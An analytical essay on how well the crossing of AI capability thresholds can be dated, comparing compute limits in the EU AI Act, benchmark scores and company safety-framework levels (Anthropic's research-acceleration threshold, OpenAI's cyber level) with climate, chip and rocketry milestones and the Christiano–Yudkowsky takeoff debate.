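OpenAI has published target dates that work more like a company roadmap than a forecast. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, OpenAI reported that it had met the first goal and kept the date for the second.

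This forecast, made eleven months ahead, was nominally perfect, but OpenAI itself defined the intern, collected the evidence and decided that it was good enough. Under the chip roadmap, a node counted only once a second company had started production, whereas no outside party had to confirm OpenAI's milestone. OpenAI also controls much of what determines the date, including how much computing power and staff time it devotes to the goal.

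It has at least published figures that others can follow. According to its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate could rise because they learn what the agents are good at, or fall because they assign harder ones.

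If the odds of success keep growing at the rate of those seven months, agents will complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. This projection is weak because it rests on only two data points, and it covers only tasks that take a person an afternoon. OpenAI has described the automated researcher as a system that can carry out larger research projects on its own, but it has not said what project length or success rate would qualify.

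## Which features do AI capability thresholds share with these cases?

OpenAI itself judged whether it had built a research intern. Many thresholds that should trigger safeguards leave just as much to the developer's judgment, while others are exact numbers in law or scores on a named test. How well anyone can date the crossing of a threshold depends largely on which kind it is.

### A limit on training compute

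The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), regulators presume that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls this threshold the most concrete of several ways to identify such models.

A developer can know in advance when a model will cross the threshold, because it allocates the computing power before training begins. The Act relies on this knowledge, so according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers must notify regulators within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it.

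Outsiders can estimate when AI models will cross a training-compute threshold by extending a trend, much as they can with a carbon budget, because both limits apply to a running total. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶. That is about fivefold growth a year, or tenfold every 17 months.

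In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will pass each limit. They project the world's total AI computing, assume that 30 to 40% of it goes into training released models, and divide that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Operations | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
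|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| over 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| over 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The last row also implies that the first model above 10²⁷ operations will probably appear in 2026, and almost certainly by the end of 2027.

Such a forecast is harder to check than to make, because many developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out that another 22 had also passed that threshold. When Epoch has to infer a model's training compute from test scores, its estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.2, which equals about six months of growth if compute increases fivefold per year.

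The larger problem is that training compute is only a proxy for capability. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, and defines the capabilities that matter as those of the most advanced models. The law therefore uses a fixed number to approximate a standard that rises as models improve. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today causes about as much warming as one emitted decades ago, but each training operation yields more capability every year. If the compute needed for a given result has kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, training a model as good as the original GPT-4 now takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the EU threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues on similar grounds that compute thresholds may fail to track risk.

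The Act requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest model so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, but regulators could no longer say years ahead how many operations it would be.

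### Scores on named tests

An AI capability threshold set as a test score is also an exact number, and forecasters measure the trend in the same units. But the test can saturate before the forecast date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organization RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often do so within two years.

In 2024 Anthropic was checking whether its models could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, according to the company's history of its safety policy. By February 2026 its models had saturated most of its autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement that its latest model could not easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

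### How a company decides that it has reached a level

The safety frameworks of the leading developers describe dangerous abilities in words and attach safeguards to them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that automates research. A company would cross it if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it came to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, plausibly largely because of automation.

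Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so the yearly growth factor is squared. If better algorithms and more computing normally make training nine times as effective each year, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in one year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It admits in the policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will determine whether the pace has doubled.

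In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not met this threshold, though it was less confident than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR reviewed the unredacted report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

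On 9 November Anthropic stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. METR (2026) also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which models, how much acceleration or when.

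Measuring the crossing directly would hardly have dated it more precisely. METR's central estimate in November was a doubling, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 50% growth a year, the true figure would take almost two and a half years to rise from 1.1 to 2.9.

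OpenAI made a similar decision much faster. Its Critical level for cybersecurity includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), expert assessments and a few days of tests on its Astra model led the company to conclude one night in August that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

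A company that acts when it can no longer rule out that its model has crossed a threshold will usually act before the model crosses it, but nobody can tell how long before. The date it acts also depends on how good its tests are, since a more precise test might have ruled out a crossing for another few months. Google DeepMind deals with the same problem by running early-warning tests, which should raise an alert before a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels".

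Companies can also move the threshold. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026 and revised the one for new biological weapons in May. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act on a model that is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold.

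### Seven features compared

| Feature | Chip half-pitch | 1.5°C | Orbital speed | Atlantic collapse | AI compute limit | AI test score | AI capability level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in advance? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | rarely |
| Trend in the same units? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Tested theory from driver to outcome? | yes | yes | yes | disputed | yes for compute, no for danger | partly | no |
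| Many parties on a shared schedule? | yes | no | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Steady effort behind the trend? | mostly | yes | no | assumed | so far | no | so far |
| Does nearing it change the growth rate? | slightly | slightly | no | yes | a little | possibly | yes |
| Crossing observable at the time? | nearly | no | yes | no | by the developer | yes | no |

The compute limit resembles 1.5°C in most rows, and the capability level resembles the Atlantic collapse.

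Most AI capability thresholds, like the point at which the Atlantic circulation would collapse, have no known numerical value. Anthropic's doubling threshold is an exception, but METR could measure the quantity it applies to only to within a factor of about 2.6.

AI capability trends and thresholds use different units. Forecasters track test scores or METR's time horizon, while the thresholds refer to abilities such as building a weapon or replacing a research team. Forecasts of the Atlantic circulation's collapse were similarly indirect, since they relied on sea-surface temperatures. Converting AI measurements into the terms of the thresholds takes considerable judgement, as METR's reviews illustrate.

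The other cases had **a tested theory**. Physics connects emissions to warming and a rocket's fuel to its speed, and chipmakers knew how a transistor should behave as it shrank. RAND notes that AI scaling laws, which relate computing to a model's average error in predicting text, have shown empirical regularity. No tested law connects that error to the ability to design a pathogen, and computing predicts test scores less closely than it predicts the error. Even a tested theory can mislead. Grace describes how physicists thought the accepted theory of superconductors ruled out any that worked at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero, until researchers found one in 1987 that worked at more than 90.

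AI developers compete without a shared schedule. By contrast, hundreds of companies planned around the chip roadmaps, and satellite builders in the 1950s aimed to launch during the International Geophysical Year. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for the company's safeguards, but not for its models' capabilities.

**Steady effort.** Carbon dioxide emissions have hardly changed in a decade, but spending on rockets surged in the 1950s, and the makers of AI models work on particular tests in bursts. The Atlantic forecast assumed that the stress would keep growing linearly. Training compute has grown steadily, and one of Kumar and Manning's two sources forecasts growth of 3.4-fold a year, which combines 2.25-fold growth in the world's supply of AI computing with 1.5-fold growth in the share of that supply in use. But that share cannot exceed 100%, and once it stops growing,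 a tenfold increase in training compute takes 2.8 years instead of 1.9.

**Feedback on the growth rate.** Chip factories became more expensive with each node, which slowed the trend a little, and warming weakens natural carbon sinks, which speeds up warming a little. The Atlantic circulation would become less resistant to disturbance as it approached a tipping point. AI could change its own trend much more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.

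Suppose a threshold is four years away at the present pace, and the pace rises by an equal percentage with each equal step of progress. If the pace has doubled by the time of the crossing, the wait is 2.9 years, and if it has quadrupled, the wait is 2.2 years. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But the trend can slow if people respond to the threshold, as OpenAI did in August by pausing some of its work on Astra. Aviation's forecast of a crash a week failed because people responded.

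Some threshold crossings are easier to observe than others. Radio operators could hear Sputnik at once, but chipmakers had to correct some node dates by a year, and climate scientists may need a decade to confirm that warming has passed 1.5°C. In AI, a developer can count its own training operations, and anyone with access to a model can test it, but Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had noticed an acceleration only after it happened.

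### Are dangerous levels tipping points?

The level at which an AI capability becomes dangerous is as uncertain as the location of a climate tipping point, but crossing it need not cause an abrupt change. Many AI risks could grow gradually, as more people become able to do harm with less skill.

Anthropic's biological thresholds lie along such a slope. The lower one concerns helping people with basic training to make known weapons, and the higher one concerns replacing the rare experts who could design new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged that the model had passed the lower threshold and fell short of the higher one, "with some uncertainty". If danger rises gradually between the two, an error of a few months in dating either one does limited harm.

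AI that speeds up AI research is a better candidate for a true tipping point. The critical value is known, as it is for a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself once each splitting atom causes at least one more to split. For AI, the threshold is a ratio of one between successive doubling times. If each doubling of AI ability takes less time than the one before, the acceleration feeds on itself, and if each takes longer, it dies away. Measuring this ratio requires comparing noisy scores over several short periods, at a company whose hiring and chip purchases also affect the pace of progress.

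Critical slowing down is a possible warning sign in the Atlantic, but nobody has established an equivalent signal for AI. RAND recommends tracking how much AI automates AI research as the most relevant leading indicator, and says monitoring should detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

The argument that AI milestones should be predictable owes much to Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He argued that because many people are trying to make AI useful, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a valuable system first. That version will already be changing the economy, so observers will see the more powerful one coming.

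Humans are an obvious counterexample, with brains only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas developers select every AI model for usefulness. That should leave fewer large gains for a small change to unlock.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that a smooth curve helps much in predicting when AI will reach a threshold. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argued that no event before human-level AI arrives would make everyone agree that it was close. Even the people doing the work can be badly wrong. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

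*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) used this point to criticize forecasts like those of Moravec and Cotra. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computer programs use computing so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A forecaster can therefore predict hardware progress correctly, as Moravec largely did, and still have no basis for dating human-level AI.

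Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours and reliably doubles every 3.6 months, but we know only that some danger begins at a horizon between one month and ten years of a person's work. AI would then reach the dangerous level sometime between July 2027 and July 2029. At the older doubling time of seven months, the window would be four years wide. Christiano's side can fairly answer that such an estimate is still useful, because people can plan to have safeguards ready by the start of the window.

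History offers evidence of both sudden jumps and predictable progress. Grace's team searched 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The team was looking for jumps, so these trends may contain more of them than most. Christiano's best examples of predictable progress are the ratings of chess programs, which climbed for decades before one beat the world champion, and the intercontinental missile, whose jump in speed people could have foreseen from the trend in rockets.

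Yudkowsky's best example is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had 4,500 times its power. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the trend in explosives, and physicists found the threshold by studying how neutrons split atoms. A defender of Christiano can reply that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, a sudden leap in spending on a field that few people had been exploring. AI companies already spend heavily, which makes a similar surprise less likely. But this reply covers only surprises caused by a leap in spending, and Grace also lists a newly discovered physical phenomenon among the likely causes.

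In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky put numbers on one of their disagreements, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both had thought the result unlikely, and their probabilities differed only by a factor of about two, so this one result cannot settle their larger disagreement. The sudden jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3 also favours Yudkowsky, though gradual progress can go undetected while scores are near zero.

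Events at Anthropic fit Christiano's picture in one respect. AI assistance with research grew over many months, and the company, METR and the public could all follow some of it before anyone declared a threshold met. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that few outsiders could have seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Yudkowsky had predicted that people would keep disagreeing about how close they were, and in November 2026 researchers with access to the same data still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July.
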